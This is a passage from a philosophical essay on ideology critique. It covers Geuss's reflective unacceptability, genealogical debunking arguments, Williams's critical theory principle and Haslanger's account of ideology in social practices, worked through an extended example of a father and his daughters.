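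The reviewer in the London Review of Books suspects that Nietzsche's example is rare. Many complaints that sound genetic are actually epistemic. Marxists, for instance, say that a belief is suspect because it comes from the experience of one class. But as Geuss points out, in a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books in 1982, the class origin is at best a "more or less reliable indicator" that the belief will present that class's interest as everyone's. The belief is defective if it does this, and its origin is only evidence that it might.

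Gilabert goes further and leaves origin out of his definition of ideology. He thinks a racist outlook that ranks some groups as less intelligent is ideological wherever it came from, and that its origin is often hard to establish.

### The same duty in other households

Obedience to father can have any one of these defects without the others.

In one household, the father is old and bedridden and stopped giving orders long ago. His daughters run everything, but they still believe that daughters obey fathers by nature. They got this belief from a book and have never had any reason to hide it. They are mistaken about nature, but the belief doesn't keep anyone in power.

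In another case, a daughter knows that her father will stop paying her younger sisters' school fees if she defies him. She concludes that she ought to obey him until they finish school. Her belief is true, she knows exactly why she holds it, and it keeps him in charge.

In a third case, the father's authority covers only hot stoves and busy roads, and the children are better off for it. Their grandmother approves of the rule because she enjoys seeing children told off. There is nothing wrong with the rule, even though her motive for approving of it is shabby.

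None of these cases is ideology in the pejorative sense. The bedridden father's daughters are mistaken, but nobody dominates them. The daughter waiting for her sisters to finish school has made no mistake, though she is dominated. Obedience in the original household has all three defects, but a critic could make a fair case with just the functional defect and either of the others.

### Why call it false?

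As Geuss presents the Frankfurt School's position, critics condemn a belief as a delusion, not for being "nasty, immoral, unpleasant" (his words, quoted in *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School*). This makes sense for most of the epistemic mistakes, but a value's effects or origin don't seem to make anything false. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books points out that a set of true beliefs can uphold an unjust arrangement by drawing attention away from the injustice, and suggests that this might explain the British monarchy's role. And inferring falsehood from a bad origin looks like the genetic fallacy.

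Geuss's answer is reflective unacceptability. A value is reflectively unacceptable to people if they would give it up on learning how they came to hold it. Applied to the eldest daughter, the argument runs like this:

1. She has standards, which she has probably never put into words, for good and bad ways of arriving at a conviction.
2. She thinks she arrived at the duty to obey in a good way, by seeing for herself that it was right.
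3. In fact she holds it because her father punished doubt.
4. By her own standards that is a bad way to arrive at a conviction, so if she knew about it she would give the duty up.

Her false belief is the one in step 2. The reviewer explains false consciousness in Habermas similarly, saying that people are wrong about how they acquired a belief and therefore wrong to think it suitable for them to hold. The argument is attractive because the critic judges the daughter by her own standards, unlike a party that claims to know her class's true consciousness.

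The argument needs a qualification, because their father also taught the girls their multiplication tables, and sent them to bed without supper when they got them wrong. Nobody stops believing that seven times eight is fifty-six because they remember being taught it this way. The eldest can check it by laying out seven rows of eight apples, so her reason for believing it no longer depends on how she learned it. The critic has to show that she has no comparable independent reason to accept the duty to obey.

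Habermas, as Geuss reads him, sets a stricter condition, on which the convictions people must reject on reflection are those they could *only* have acquired under coercion. This is much harder to show. Some women enter convents and vow obedience without anyone forcing them, so people can evidently come to value obedience freely. A critic might still show that this daughter would drop the duty if she knew its history, but nothing would follow about what other people should think of obedience.

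### How a value can be false

The argument also lets a critic call a value false without deciding whether there are moral truths. Gilabert remarks that Geuss isn't fully clear about whether claims about what is right, or what is good for a person, can be true or false. But Geuss did reject an assumption that makes the question seem urgent, which he attributed to Habermas, that whatever isn't knowledge must be an arbitrary preference. Geuss observes that a very hungry person who decides to eat hasn't made an arbitrary choice, but that this doesn't make eating a form of knowledge. A value can likewise have good or bad support even if it is neither true nor false.

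So "false" has to mean something else when critics apply it to a value. They may mean that the value rests on a false belief, as obedience does if the daughters obey because they think nature requires it. They may mean that the holder is mistaken about why she holds it. Or they may mean "false" as in "false friend", someone who doesn't do us the good we expect. A false value in this sense goes against the interests of the person who lives by it, so a critic who uses the word this way needs an account of those interests.

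### Wants and real interests

The second daughter wants to please her father more than anything else, but pleasing him may not be in her interest. Geuss begins with needs, which he defines as what a person or a society must have to function successfully, such as food. An agent's interests, he says, concern how her desires "could be rationally integrated into a coherent 'good life'". People can be wrong about this, like the person in one of his examples who wants to spend every waking hour drinking gin. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books adds that people who consult a doctor are often in a similar position, because someone else can see better than they can what they have reason to do.

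*On Needs and Interests* (2006), a set of notes on Geuss's book, summarises two approaches he considers for defining people's real interests. On the perfect-knowledge approach, a person's real interests are the ones she would have if she knew everything. On the optimal-conditions approach, they are the ones she would form in good conditions, including freedom from deprivation and coercion, and at least minimally correct information.

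Nobody has perfect knowledge, so nobody can ask the all-knowing second daughter what she wants. Information also may not undo the effects of her fear. She could know every fact about her father, including that he will never change, and still want his approval above everything, because she has spent thirty years afraid of losing it.

The optimal-conditions approach deals with the fear, but somebody has to decide which conditions are good enough. It is easy to agree that she should be free from hunger and threats, but harder to say whether she should also live away from home, for how long, and whether her friends should think well or badly of obedience. A critic who keeps adjusting the conditions until she wants her independence has assumed what he set out to show. And if the conditions differ too much from her life, the woman who would have grown up in them may have little in common with her.

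Each approach also seems to need the other. The second daughter can't know whether she would enjoy running a shop until she has been free to try it, and that freedom won't do her much good if she has never heard of a woman who runs one.

In 2019 Geuss complained that some readers had misread him as claiming dogmatically that people have real interests independent of how they themselves construct them. Gilabert defends a similar view, that some things are good for people and that people have reason to want them even if they don't. One of his examples of an ideological story is the conviction that everyone ought to work rather than be a "parasite", almost regardless of what work is on offer. A packer who takes pride in never having missed a shift might keep this conviction however long he thought about it. Gilabert could still say that the job stunts him and that the conviction works against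 him. If the packer's interests instead depend on what he would want in better conditions, the critic has to show that he would come to want something else.

### Whose standards?

Reflective unacceptability depends on people's standards for acquiring convictions, and Geuss and Habermas disagree about where these standards come from. Habermas, whose test is a discussion without threats, held that everyone who speaks is already committed to the same standards. In his view, we must all reject convictions that we could only have acquired under coercion, and we all tacitly agree on what coercion is. Geuss found it hard to attribute such commitments to ninth-century French serfs or to Egyptians before the first dynasty. He called the result "a transcendental deduction of a series of non-facts". By "transcendental" he meant the claim that all communication has necessary conditions, from which we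 can work out in advance how everyone must judge and act.

A serf might learn that an earlier lord beat the duty of service into his grandfather, and reply that a duty handed down from one's grandfather is the best kind. On Habermas's view, he is ignoring a standard that he already accepts without knowing it. But if standards belong to particular groups, he may not hold that standard. The critic would then have to argue from something else the serf cares about, such as whether the lord has kept his side of the bargain.

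Martin Jay, in the Hannah Arendt Center's *Geuss, Habermas, and the Rose of Unreason*, objects that Geuss makes Habermas too easy to criticise, since Habermas has spent years moving away from transcendental claims. The philosopher Seyla Benhabib likewise replied that Habermas was only analysing what we presuppose when we speak. Geuss (2019), in *Presuppositions*, answered with a comparison to chess. If I start a game and then ignore the rules, you can fairly say that I'm no longer playing chess, but I may have something more important to do. If the rules of discussion are like that, Habermas can't use them to show that people who reject them have made a mistake. Jay's defence may be fair, but without transcendental claims Habermas would have less to say to the serf.

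Geuss also doubts that unlimited discussion would produce agreement. He wrote that he didn't expect to reach a consensus with supporters of Brexit even if they talked indefinitely under ideal conditions. *Why I Believe in Communicative Action* (Public Seminar, 2019), a reply to Geuss, questions whether this example works as an objection to Habermas. The example is weak evidence, since nobody has debated Brexit under ideal conditions. Geuss is more convincing when he argues that people's identities rarely change through argument alone, and change more through long experience, outside events and new ways of living.

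### What if they don't agree?

In Geuss's account, a critical theory has to fit the evidence, but unlike a vet's diagnosis of a flock, it must also be freely accepted by those it is about. The critic tells people that they hold a value only because they don't know where it came from, and that they would give it up if they knew. This is partly a prediction about them, so their response is part of the test of the theory.

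This gives the people concerned a say, but both of their possible answers are hard to interpret. If the eldest daughter rejects her aunt's account, the aunt can say that the father's teaching has gone deeper than anyone thought. If the aunt can always say this, no refusal will count against her account. If the daughter accepts the account, she may do so because she has moved in with her aunt and doesn't want to upset her. Geuss requires the assent to be free, but the critic and her audience may disagree about what that means, just as they may about optimal conditions.

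One partial remedy is for the critic to say beforehand what would show that she is mistaken. The aunt might say that she was wrong about her niece if the niece sees the evidence, spends a year in lodgings with money of her own, and still thinks she ought to obey. This would give the niece a way to prove her aunt wrong, though it wouldn't settle what freedom is.

Suppose the whole family now believes the aunt's story. The eldest stops believing she has a duty to obey, but the money is still in her father's name. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books warns that a long-accepted institution can survive well after everyone has stopped believing in it.

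Her brother, who expects to inherit the house and their father's authority, still thinks obedience is good. He may not be deluded. The same reviewer points out that an institution one person comes to see as illegitimate may serve other people's real interests, in which case their support for it needn't be false consciousness. The critic can tell the brother that he is being unfair to his sisters, but that is a moral complaint rather than a charge of false consciousness.

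The second daughter also keeps the duty, but now because her father is old and frightened of losing his place in the house, and she thinks doing as he asks is a kindness. She knows how she first came to believe in obedience and doesn't think it matters any more. For her the value is now reflectively acceptable, although it still helps to keep him in charge. Anyone who wants to criticise it will have to talk about what she and her sisters lose by it.

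The youngest has no new reason. She says everybody learns right and wrong from somebody, she learned it from her father, and she sees no reason to start again. Habermas would say that she is committed to a standard that rules this out. Gilabert could tell her that obedience is bad for her, whatever she thinks of its origin. Under Geuss's test, the critic has no grounds for calling her value false unless it fails some other standard she holds.

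## Does a value's origin in someone else's interest count against it?

The youngest daughter, who still believes in obedience after hearing her aunt's story, has a point when she says that everybody learns right and wrong from somebody. Most teachers also have some interest in what they teach. A shopkeeper who teaches his son not to steal, for example, benefits when people don't steal. If a teacher's interest were enough to discredit a value, it would discredit almost all values, including the ones behind the aunt's own complaint about the father.

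### The genetic fallacy

The youngest could accuse her aunt of the genetic fallacy, since a bad origin doesn't prove a belief false. The aunt's story causes a common unease, the worry that the accidental origins of our beliefs and values will turn out to discredit them. Srinivasan (2019) calls this "genealogical anxiety" in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*.

Many earlier analytic philosophers thought the worry was confused. In 1938 the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery (how a physicist comes upon a theorem) from the context of justification (how the facts support it). *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward 2010) explains that Reichenbach left discovery to psychologists and historians, and thought it didn't bear on whether anyone should believe the theorem. He had a personal reason to insist on this, because the Nazis had dismissed him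 from his post in Berlin and condemned theories, including his, for having Jewish authors. Srinivasan thinks he drew the distinction to answer them. Anyone who lets a belief's origin count against it ought to be able to explain what was wrong with the Nazis' objection, other than that it targeted Jews.

The charge is strongest as a dilemma. Suppose we set out all the reasons for and against a duty to obey. If the reasons in favour are good, we can accept the duty because of them, and if they are bad, we can reject it on that ground. Either way, it doesn't matter who taught the duty, so the father's interest is irrelevant.

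The usual reply is that a belief's origin can't refute it but can take away someone's reason for holding it, because the origin is sometimes that reason. Ward borrows an example from the philosopher Larry Wright. A clunking noise causes me to believe that my car needs servicing, and it is also my evidence for that belief. If I then find that a friend has hidden a loose spanner under the bonnet, I learn more about where my belief came from and lose my evidence for it, though the car may still need servicing.

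The Greek poet Xenophanes made a similar point about the gods in the sixth century BC, remarking that if horses could paint, they would paint their gods with horses' bodies. This makes human-looking statues poor evidence that the gods look like us, though it doesn't prove that they look nothing like us.

### Having a reason and believing for that reason

In *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology*, Rosen imagines a people without scientific astronomy who believe that the earth goes round the sun. They believe it because they identify the sun with their ruler and the earth with his subjects. Their belief is true, and there are excellent reasons for it, but they don't have any of those reasons.

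The eldest daughter is in a better position because she has noticed the missing winter coat, even if her belief still rests on her father's teaching. In the terms Schechter uses in *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief*, the missing coat gives her propositional justification, but her belief isn't *doxastically* justified until she bases it on the coat. She can therefore repair her belief without changing her mind, by thinking about the coat until her confidence depends on it rather than on her father's teaching. Rosen's sun-worshippers would first need new evidence, such as observations through a telescope.

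Schechter also distinguishes a belief's origin, which affects whether the belief is well based to begin with, from what someone is told about that origin. Being told affects what it is reasonable to believe from then on, even if the information is wrong. If the aunt made up the bedtime drill, but the eldest had every reason to trust her, the eldest should still become less confident. Someone malicious could do a good deal of damage with false stories of this kind, so critics who expose origins should have evidence for their accounts.

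### The debunking argument in steps

We can now set out the argument against the daughters' belief that their father is benevolent.

1. The daughters believe that their father is benevolent because he taught them so.
2. He gains from their believing it.
3. He therefore has a reason to teach it whether or not it is true, and would probably have taught it even if it were false.
4. If so, his teaching and the conviction it produced are little or no evidence that he is benevolent.
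5. The daughters have no other evidence.
6. So they should be hardly more confident of his benevolence than they would have been without his teaching.

A teacher's interest in a belief supports only the third step. It makes his word less informative, because he would have taught the belief even if it were false. It doesn't make the belief false. It doesn't support the first step either, because people can gain from a belief that they did nothing to spread. An umbrella seller profits when everyone expects rain, but people usually expect rain because they see clouds.

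A teacher's interest in a belief doesn't always count against it. A father gains when his four-year-old believes that the stove burns, since he doesn't want to pay for a doctor. But he gains only because the belief is true. The critic should therefore ask whether a belief would have served its teacher just as well if it had been false.

Schechter gives an example that closely resembles the father's case. Suppose I get all my beliefs about Europa, one of Jupiter's moons, from an eminent astrobiologist, and then learn that she loves to mislead people who aren't scientists. Until then, I had a good explanation of how my beliefs could have come out true, namely that she knew the facts and told me. She still knows the facts, but I can no longer assume that she told me them. Similarly, the father knows his own motives better than anyone, and his daughters' trust in him made sense until they saw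 what he stood to gain by misleading them.

By contrast, many irrelevant causes of a belief don't undermine the belief. Schechter once felt hungry, opened his fridge and saw that the bulb had burned out. His hunger had nothing to do with the bulb, but it led him to open the door, and then he could see the bulb for himself.

The Nazis' objection fails at the third and fifth steps. A physicist's ancestry does not give him a reason to publish a theory regardless of whether it is true, and other physicists can test the theory without knowing his ancestry.

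So far the argument has been about a fact, the father's benevolence. Schechter extends it to other states of mind by replacing truth with "fittingness", or roughly correctness. A fear of bears is fitting if bears are dangerous. A person who learns that a party hypnotist gave him his desire to dance like a chicken has less reason to think the desire is fitting. In another example, which Schechter credits to Matti Eklund, someone learns that a privileged group deliberately spread her moral concepts to protect its position. We can therefore apply the argument to a value without deciding whether values can be true, but we need some idea of what would make the value a good one to hold.

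### How far should confidence fall?

Suppose a new neighbour knows nothing about the father and thinks he is as likely to be benevolent as not. She then meets his children, who are convinced that he is benevolent. Suppose also that children become convinced of this if, and only if, their father teaches it to them. How much should their conviction affect her opinion?

Suppose that 100 of 200 fathers are benevolent, and that 95 of those 100 teach their children that father is benevolent. If 95 of the other 100 fathers teach it too, 190 households have convinced children and 95 of those have a benevolent father, so the neighbour should stay at even odds on whether the father is benevolent. If only 60 of the others teach it, 155 households have convinced children, and 95 of those, or about 61 per cent, have a benevolent father. The children's conviction is then weak evidence that their father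 is benevolent.

| Chance that a benevolent father teaches it | Chance that another father teaches it | Probability that he is benevolent, given convinced children |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

In each row, we multiply the starting odds by the ratio of the first number to the second. The more often fathers who aren't benevolent would teach the same lesson, therefore, the stronger the debunking. When the ratio is one, the neighbour goes back to her prior, the probability she would have assigned without the children's conviction. If she started out thinking that four fathers in five are benevolent, she would still give this father a four in five chance of being benevolent. A belief can therefore lose all the support it had from a teacher and still probably be true. To disbelieve it, she would need evidence against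 it, such as the bank book with the missing school fees.

The last row is an exception. In it, benevolent fathers seldom teach the lesson and the others nearly always do, so a child's conviction is evidence that the father is not benevolent. DiPaolo and Simpson (2016), in *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief*, argue that indoctrination is "anti-reliable" in something like this way. They have in mind methods meant to make people believe what they would otherwise reject. Their example is Ernest, a New York minister of the 1880s who preaches against votes for women. He was once interested in feminist ideas, but his seminary teachers chastised him for it, and his community then reinforced the opposite view.

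However, people reject truths as well as falsehoods, and a school may drill its pupils in arithmetic because they would never learn it otherwise. To rate a belief as less probable than its prior, a critic needs some evidence that people use this method more for false beliefs than for true ones. Punishing doubt might be a sign of that, since a teacher with good evidence could show it to the doubters.

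### Does the origin matter in itself?

Some philosophers accept that stories like the aunt's can make a difference, but think the origin matters only because it draws attention to something else. According to Roger White, when we worry that we hold a belief because of our upbringing, we should worry instead that intelligent, well-informed people disagree. DiPaolo and Simpson reply that a devout believer already knows that other people disagree, and thinks she has allowed for it. If her upbringing also taught her to think little of those people's judgement, reminding her that they disagree won't help her much.

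The household is also awkward for White's view. Nobody in it disagrees with the father, but the aunt's story still seems to matter. Andreas Mogensen's answer is that disagreement can count even when it is missing, if it is missing for arbitrary reasons. But the eldest can find out why it is missing only by learning what her father did to doubters, so she still needs the story about origins.

Brian Leiter is the most confident defender of suspicion. In *The Hermeneutics of Suspicion* (2005), he reads Marx, Nietzsche and Freud as criticising conscious beliefs by explaining their real causes. In one of his examples, heirs have no moral claim to the money they inherit, but people think an inheritance tax is immoral because that belief suits the ruling classes. In *The Relevance of Motives, or the Hermeneutics of Suspicion* (2003), a post on his blog, he defends such explanations with an example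 of Edmund Gettier's. Smith has good evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he concludes that the person who gets the job will have ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief was true and justified, but he didn't know it. Leiter concludes that beliefs with the wrong sort of cause fall short of knowledge, so we have reason to be suspicious of them, and "nothing more".

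Leiter's conclusion is suitably modest, but Gettier's example doesn't support it. Leiter attributes the problem to a gap between Smith's justification and the cause of his belief, but Smith's evidence about Jones does cause his belief. It just has no connection with the coins that make the belief true. Smith also remains justified, so the example can't explain why we should doubt a belief as well as deny that it is knowledge. We need the third step of the debunking argument for that, namely that the belief would have arisen whether or not it was true. The inheritance tax case needs the first step as well. Rich families would no doubt like everyone to oppose the tax, but a bus driver may oppose it because he wants to leave his flat to his daughter.

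Srinivasan raises the harder problem that we seem to need some values already to judge whether a way of forming values is any good. Suppose a critic tells her that she is a feminist only because left-wing teachers indoctrinated her. She can answer that she relies on reflection about women's experiences, and that it is the sexist who merely believes what he was brought up to believe. The critic will say that she can prefer her method to the sexist's only by assuming that feminism is right. But if he says her method is no better than indoctrination, he is assuming that feminism isn't justified, which is what he had to show. Srinivasan adds that the critic's own principles about knowledge have a local history too, and that one of them is especially popular among people who recently studied philosophy at Oxford. If an accidental origin is enough to undermine a belief, it undermines his principles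 as well as her feminism.

In *On the Relevance of Etiology to Justification* (2023), Leiter answers both her and White. According to the abstract on Leiter Reports, he uses examples from Marx and Nietzsche to argue that a belief's origin bears directly on whether the believer is justified.

Each side has a point about a different kind of case. Whether the father is benevolent is a matter of fact, and the neighbour can find out what selfish fathers tell their children without first deciding whether this one is selfish. The duty to obey can't be tested this way, because we can't compare societies where daughters really ought to obey with societies where they needn't and count how many of each teach the duty. To criticise a value, the critic has to rely on standards that its holder shares. The eldest, for example, probably agrees that sending doubters to bed without supper is a poor way to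 find out what daughters owe their fathers.

### Williams's critical theory principle

Bernard Williams, a British moral philosopher, turned this thought into a condition on political power. According to his critical theory principle, people's agreement that a power is rightful "does not count if the acceptance itself is produced by the coercive power" in question. He developed the principle in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) and used it again in the posthumous *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005).

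Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, explains the theory of legitimacy that the critical theory principle belongs to. Williams thought that politics begins with the problem of securing order, protection, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation. A tyrant can keep order by terrorising everyone, but people wanted order partly so that nobody would terrorise them. A state therefore has to meet what Williams called the Basic Legitimation Demand, by offering each of its subjects an acceptable justification of its power. The justification has to make sense to them as a claim to authority, given their history and culture. On its own, this condition could be met by a tyrant who used schools to train his subjects to find him legitimate, and the critical theory principle is meant to prevent that.

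Williams proposed testing a belief by imagining that the people who hold it properly understood how they came to hold it, and asking whether they would then give it up. This is close to Geuss's idea of reflective unacceptability. Prinz and Rossi (2017), in *Political realism as ideology critique*, quote Williams on where the reflection should start. Almost any belief would pass if the reflection appealed only to what people already believe, but the test would add nothing distinctive if it appealed only to an outsider's standards. So people should start from their present beliefs and criticise them, asking, for example, whether they have any way of judging their instructors that the instructors didn't give them.

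Williams concluded that a person has "no reason to go on accepting" a moral claim once she learns that she accepts it only because somebody's power made her accept it, and that her accepting it serves their interest. These conditions match the debunking argument quite well. The first rules out other support for the claim, and the second explains why the powerful would have taught it even if it were false.

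Prinz and Rossi suspect that Williams relies on a moral premise. He describes a state that fails the test as unjust, and hopes the test will help disadvantaged people towards the "most basic sense of freedom", that of not being in someone else's power. If a belief is bad because a violation of freedom produced it, they argue, then the violation is all that is wrong with it, and tracing the belief's origin only helps us find that violation. But Williams needs the premise, or something like it, only to say that the rulers have wronged their subjects. He can say without it that the subjects have lost their reason for the belief.

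Aytac objects that the principle doesn't fit Williams's political realism, the view that standards for politics should come from politics itself and not from prior moral theory. Williams's crucial political distinction is between ruling people and merely dominating them, and the principle is supposed to detect subtle domination. Aytac describes a ruler who discriminates against one group, the outsiders. This gives everyone else, the insiders, a strong sense of belonging with the ruler, and they accept her authority only because of that feeling. Her coercive power has produced their acceptance, so by Williams's principle it doesn't count, even though she hasn't coerced the insiders themselves. Aytac compares them to a citizen who hears that the police have arrested a violent man and becomes careless about walking home at night. Police power has led her into a foolish belief, but the police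 don't dominate her. The ruler may also share the insiders' bias, and then she isn't keeping anything from them.

Aytac would therefore add the condition that the power must be exercised, directly or indirectly, over the people whose acceptance is in question. Compulsory indoctrination and censorship would still fail. This may well be a better way to tell whom a state dominates, but it doesn't make the insiders' loyalty any better founded. They would feel it whether or not the ruler deserved it, so they have as much reason to distrust their loyalty as before, and the outsiders have rather more.

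In *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, Newey (2019) doubts that anyone can apply the principle to the cases that matter. He takes it to involve asking whether people would still accept a regime without its coercion. Suppose that the state indoctrinated a citizen as a boy. Without the indoctrination, he might have rejected the state or accepted it anyway, and we have no basis for choosing which of these possible lives to consult. Newey also thinks the test would discredit too many beliefs. Schools teach habits of obedience throughout the day, not only in citizenship lessons, but they also force children to learn Boyle's law, and nobody thinks this discredits the law. He suspects that people judge whether a regime's support is genuine by whether they already like the regime.

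Newey's example of Boyle's law is easier to answer than he allows. Pupils can check the law by halving the volume of air in a sealed syringe and finding that the pressure has doubled, just as the eldest can check her multiplication tables. Newey's question about life without coercion is also slightly different from Williams's. A woman who would have chosen obedience in a convent without being coerced might still admit that, as things are, she values it only because her father frightened her. Williams asks what she would do on learning that, and she can at least try to answer.

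Citizens have no independent way to check whether they have a duty to obey the state. Newey uses the term "power loop" for a situation in which an authority tries to justify itself to the people under its power, and the attempt is itself an exercise of that power. For example, a ministry of education might issue a compulsory civics textbook that explains why citizens should obey the government. The explanation might be sound, but pupils who find it convincing can't tell from their conviction alone whether the ministry has argued well or taught them to be easily convinced.

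### When the arguments run out

Rosen, otherwise a severe critic of the theory of ideology, thinks a view's origins are worth considering when neither logic nor evidence can settle the matter. Philosophers often end up with several positions that contradict each other, although each is coherent and fits the known facts. In such cases, Rosen finds it reasonable to ask why people hold a view, and to distrust it if its appeal lies in the comfort it gives. He accepts that no motive, however dubious, could disprove a view.

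He uses the method himself against the belief that society is a self-maintaining organism. He argues that people came to take this belief for granted partly for reasons that weren't rational or scientific. He denies that he is turning the theory of ideology against itself, because he doesn't claim that society produced the belief to preserve itself.

Rosen's permission covers many disputes about values, because logic and evidence often leave them open. If the youngest finds the arguments for and against obedience evenly balanced, and notices that she leans towards it because disobeying still frightens her, she should give that leaning little weight. She would then be undecided about obedience rather than opposed to it.

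The argument has no such force against a value that people have other reasons to hold. The father taught his daughters to be honest because he wanted to know where they had been. Since then they have lent each other money, shared out the chores and kept each other's secrets, and found that they can't do any of this with someone who lies. Even without his teaching, they would have a good reason to value honesty.

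The eldest's reason for obeying, that it keeps the family together, is harder to assess. This is a factual claim, and she could test it by looking at nearby families where the daughters do as they please. But she may also have learned from her father that a family must stay together no matter what. If so, both beliefs come from him, and she can't use one as independent support for the other. She would have to ask whether what she has got from living with her family was worth what she gave up.

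A critic who finds that a value has independent support can still object to its effects. Prescott-Couch (2023), in *Genealogy beyond Debunking*, thinks debunking readings of Nietzsche face serious difficulties, and argues that history can also help us assess a value's worth. Srinivasan gives the modern example of the historian Samuel Moyn, who argues that talk of human rights has helped powerful states justify intervening abroad while global inequality grew. The philosopher John Tasioulas objects that this blames human rights for the failings of the people who try to implement them. Moyn can agree that torture is wrong, whoever gains from saying so, and still think that people who talk about justice only in terms of human rights will overlook inequality.

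## Why does Haslanger place ideology in social practices?

The debunking argument can undermine people's reasons for a belief, but it is less useful against something they do together and would keep doing whatever they believed. Sally Haslanger, a philosopher at MIT, thinks much of what critics call ideology consists of such shared activities. Since 2007 she has developed an account that places ideology in social practices, such as dressing for school, sharing out housework and growing food. She worked out part of it in disagreement with Tommie Shelby, a philosopher who takes ideology to consist of widely held beliefs.

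### Ideology as shared belief

Shelby thinks we have to know what kind of thing racism is before we can say what is wrong with it. If we assumed it was a reaction to other people's customs, for example, we would recommend tolerance, which would do little good if racists weren't reacting to customs. He considers racism a type of ideology. He defines an ideology as "a widely held set of loosely associated beliefs and implicit judgments" that misrepresents important facts about society and, by doing so, brings about injustice or keeps it going. Haslanger (2017), in *Racism, Ideology, and Social Movements*, quotes this definition and argues against part of it.

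A critic who accepts the definition has to show both error and injustice. Scientists can help show the error by finding that laziness isn't distributed by race, or that races as most people imagine them don't exist. The critic can draw on political philosophy to show the injustice, as Shelby does with John Rawls's theory of justice. Shelby counts oversimplification, half-truth and hasty generalisation as errors, as well as false beliefs, so his account would cover a man who can recite accurate crime figures for a poor district but has never asked whether there are any jobs there.

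Shelby emphasises error because he thinks ideologies sustain domination by misleading people. If enough people recognised the errors, he argues, the domination would become less stable, other things being equal. He doesn't expect a biology lecture to make a racist give up racism. He also accepts that other things may not be equal, for instance when one class controls the newspapers.

Haslanger agrees that ideology sustains injustice, and she doesn't object to refuting false beliefs. But she doubts that shared beliefs can explain why racial inequality lasts. If millions of people share a false belief, its truth can't explain why they hold it, so we still need to know where they got it. The inequality has also outlasted many of the beliefs used to justify it. In the United States, legal segregation replaced slavery, and mass imprisonment and ghettos followed segregation, while the accepted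 justifications changed.

She adds that people can disagree and still share an ideology. Suppose one villager calls a girl a slut and another insists that she is chaste. They believe opposite things about her, but both sort girls into sluts and chaste girls, and a critic would object to the sorting. Shelby could reply that the villagers do share a belief, namely that a girl's worth depends on her sexual conduct. He also includes implicit judgments in his definition of ideology, and Haslanger admits that his view may be subtler than the one she attacks. Her better point is that the villagers could hardly have formed either belief if their language lacked the words "slut" and "chaste".

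### Are crop-tops cute?

This line of work began with an example in Haslanger's *But Mom, Crop-Tops Are Cute!* (2007). A girl of about twelve asks her parents for money to buy a crop-top. They say crop-tops are too revealing. She answers that everyone knows they're cute, and that she doesn't want to be a dork. Her parents reply that crop-tops are not cute and that she won't be a dork if she wears her track suit.

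The parents seem to have a point, but the daughter knows more about her school than they do. Whether a girl there is a dork depends on how the other pupils respond to her. If they treat girls in track suits as dorks, then girls in track suits are dorks, and a girl who hasn't noticed this will have a miserable year. Haslanger turns the example into a puzzle:

1. It is true at this school that girls who wear track suits are dorks.
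2. The daughter should believe what is true, so she should believe this.
3. The pupils' believing it helps to make it true.
4. It would be better if it weren't true.
5. So the daughter shouldn't believe it.

One way out is to say that "should" means two things here. Given the evidence, the daughter should believe that girls in track suits are dorks, but morally she shouldn't. Haslanger doesn't think this is enough. People can't usually change their beliefs for moral reasons, and if the parents threatened to halve the girl's allowance unless she gave up the belief, she could only look for better reasons to do so or lie. Something also seems wrong with the category "dork" itself. If the daughter had said that the girls in track suits were all on the track team, her parents wouldn't have objected to the distinction between girls on the team and girls who aren't. Being on the team and being a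 dork are both social facts, but being a dork seems partly an illusion.

Haslanger explains how both sides can be right by borrowing an idea from the philosopher John MacFarlane. Fred says the oatmeal is yummy, and Ginger says it isn't. If each were only reporting a personal taste, they wouldn't be disagreeing. MacFarlane proposes that they disagree about a single claim whose truth depends on the standards of whoever is assessing it. Haslanger replaces personal taste with a social milieu, which consists of the structures a person lives within. These include shared habits of seeing and responding, as well as the clothes, buildings and other things people use. "Crop-tops are cute" is then true as assessed from the daughter's milieu and false as assessed from her parents'. No girl can make track suits cute at school by deciding to like them, so what counts as cute isn't simply a matter of opinion.

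If this is right, the parents can't criticise the daughter just by telling her that what she says is false. She can say the same to them, and each will be right by the standards of their own milieu. The parents could claim that their milieu is better by some standard that doesn't depend on either one, but standards of knowledge alone may not help. Haslanger imagines a class in which everybody has to agree with Hannah about what is cute, which makes agreeing with her a very reliable way of finding out what is cute there.

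The parents might do better to look for common ground, something both sides already accept. Perhaps the daughter hates the way boys at school talk about her friends' bodies. If her parents can connect the crop-top to that talk, she owes them an answer. But looking for common ground doesn't favour either side. In another of Haslanger's examples, a daughter wants to take a girl to the school dance and her parents object. Haslanger thinks this daughter may well be right, but her parents could look for common ground too. In 2007 Haslanger left open what would make one milieu better than another.

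Haslanger considers the crop-top belief ideology in the pejorative sense because the fashion subordinates girls. It sexualises twelve-year-olds and marginalises the chubby ones. She also cites experiments in which girls did worse on maths tests after being reminded of their gender. Researchers have since struggled to reproduce that result in larger studies, so her other reasons are stronger. Each of those is a judgement about harm or unfairness, which doesn't follow from how the pupils use the word "cute".

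### How "women are nurturing" enters a conversation

A sentence can also describe the facts fairly well and still mislead people about their cause. In *Ideology, Generics, and Common Ground* (2010), Haslanger considers generics, which are general sentences without a word like "all" or "most", such as "women are nurturing". One woman who can't stand babies doesn't refute that sentence, and it is hard to say what would. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie points out that people accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although fewer than one mosquito in a hundred carries it, and reject "books are paperbacks", although more than 80 per cent of books are.

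Generics also differ in what they suggest about causes. When we hear "dogs have four legs", we think that Fido has four legs because he is a dog, and that something has gone wrong with a dog that has three. We don't hear "barns are red" this way, because being a barn doesn't make anything red and there is nothing wrong with a green one. Haslanger thinks people ordinarily hear "women are nurturing" as they hear the sentence about dogs, and take it to imply that women are nurturing because of something about women as such.

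We can explain how this implication gets into a conversation using what philosophers of language call common ground, which is whatever the people talking take for granted together. Haslanger (2014) argues in *The normal, the natural and the good* that common ground includes, by default, the assumption that kinds of things have essences. For example, a ward manager might tell a staff meeting, "Women are nurturing, so let's have Anna sit with the families."

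1. The people at the meeting already assume, without thinking about it, that things of a kind behave alike because of what they are.
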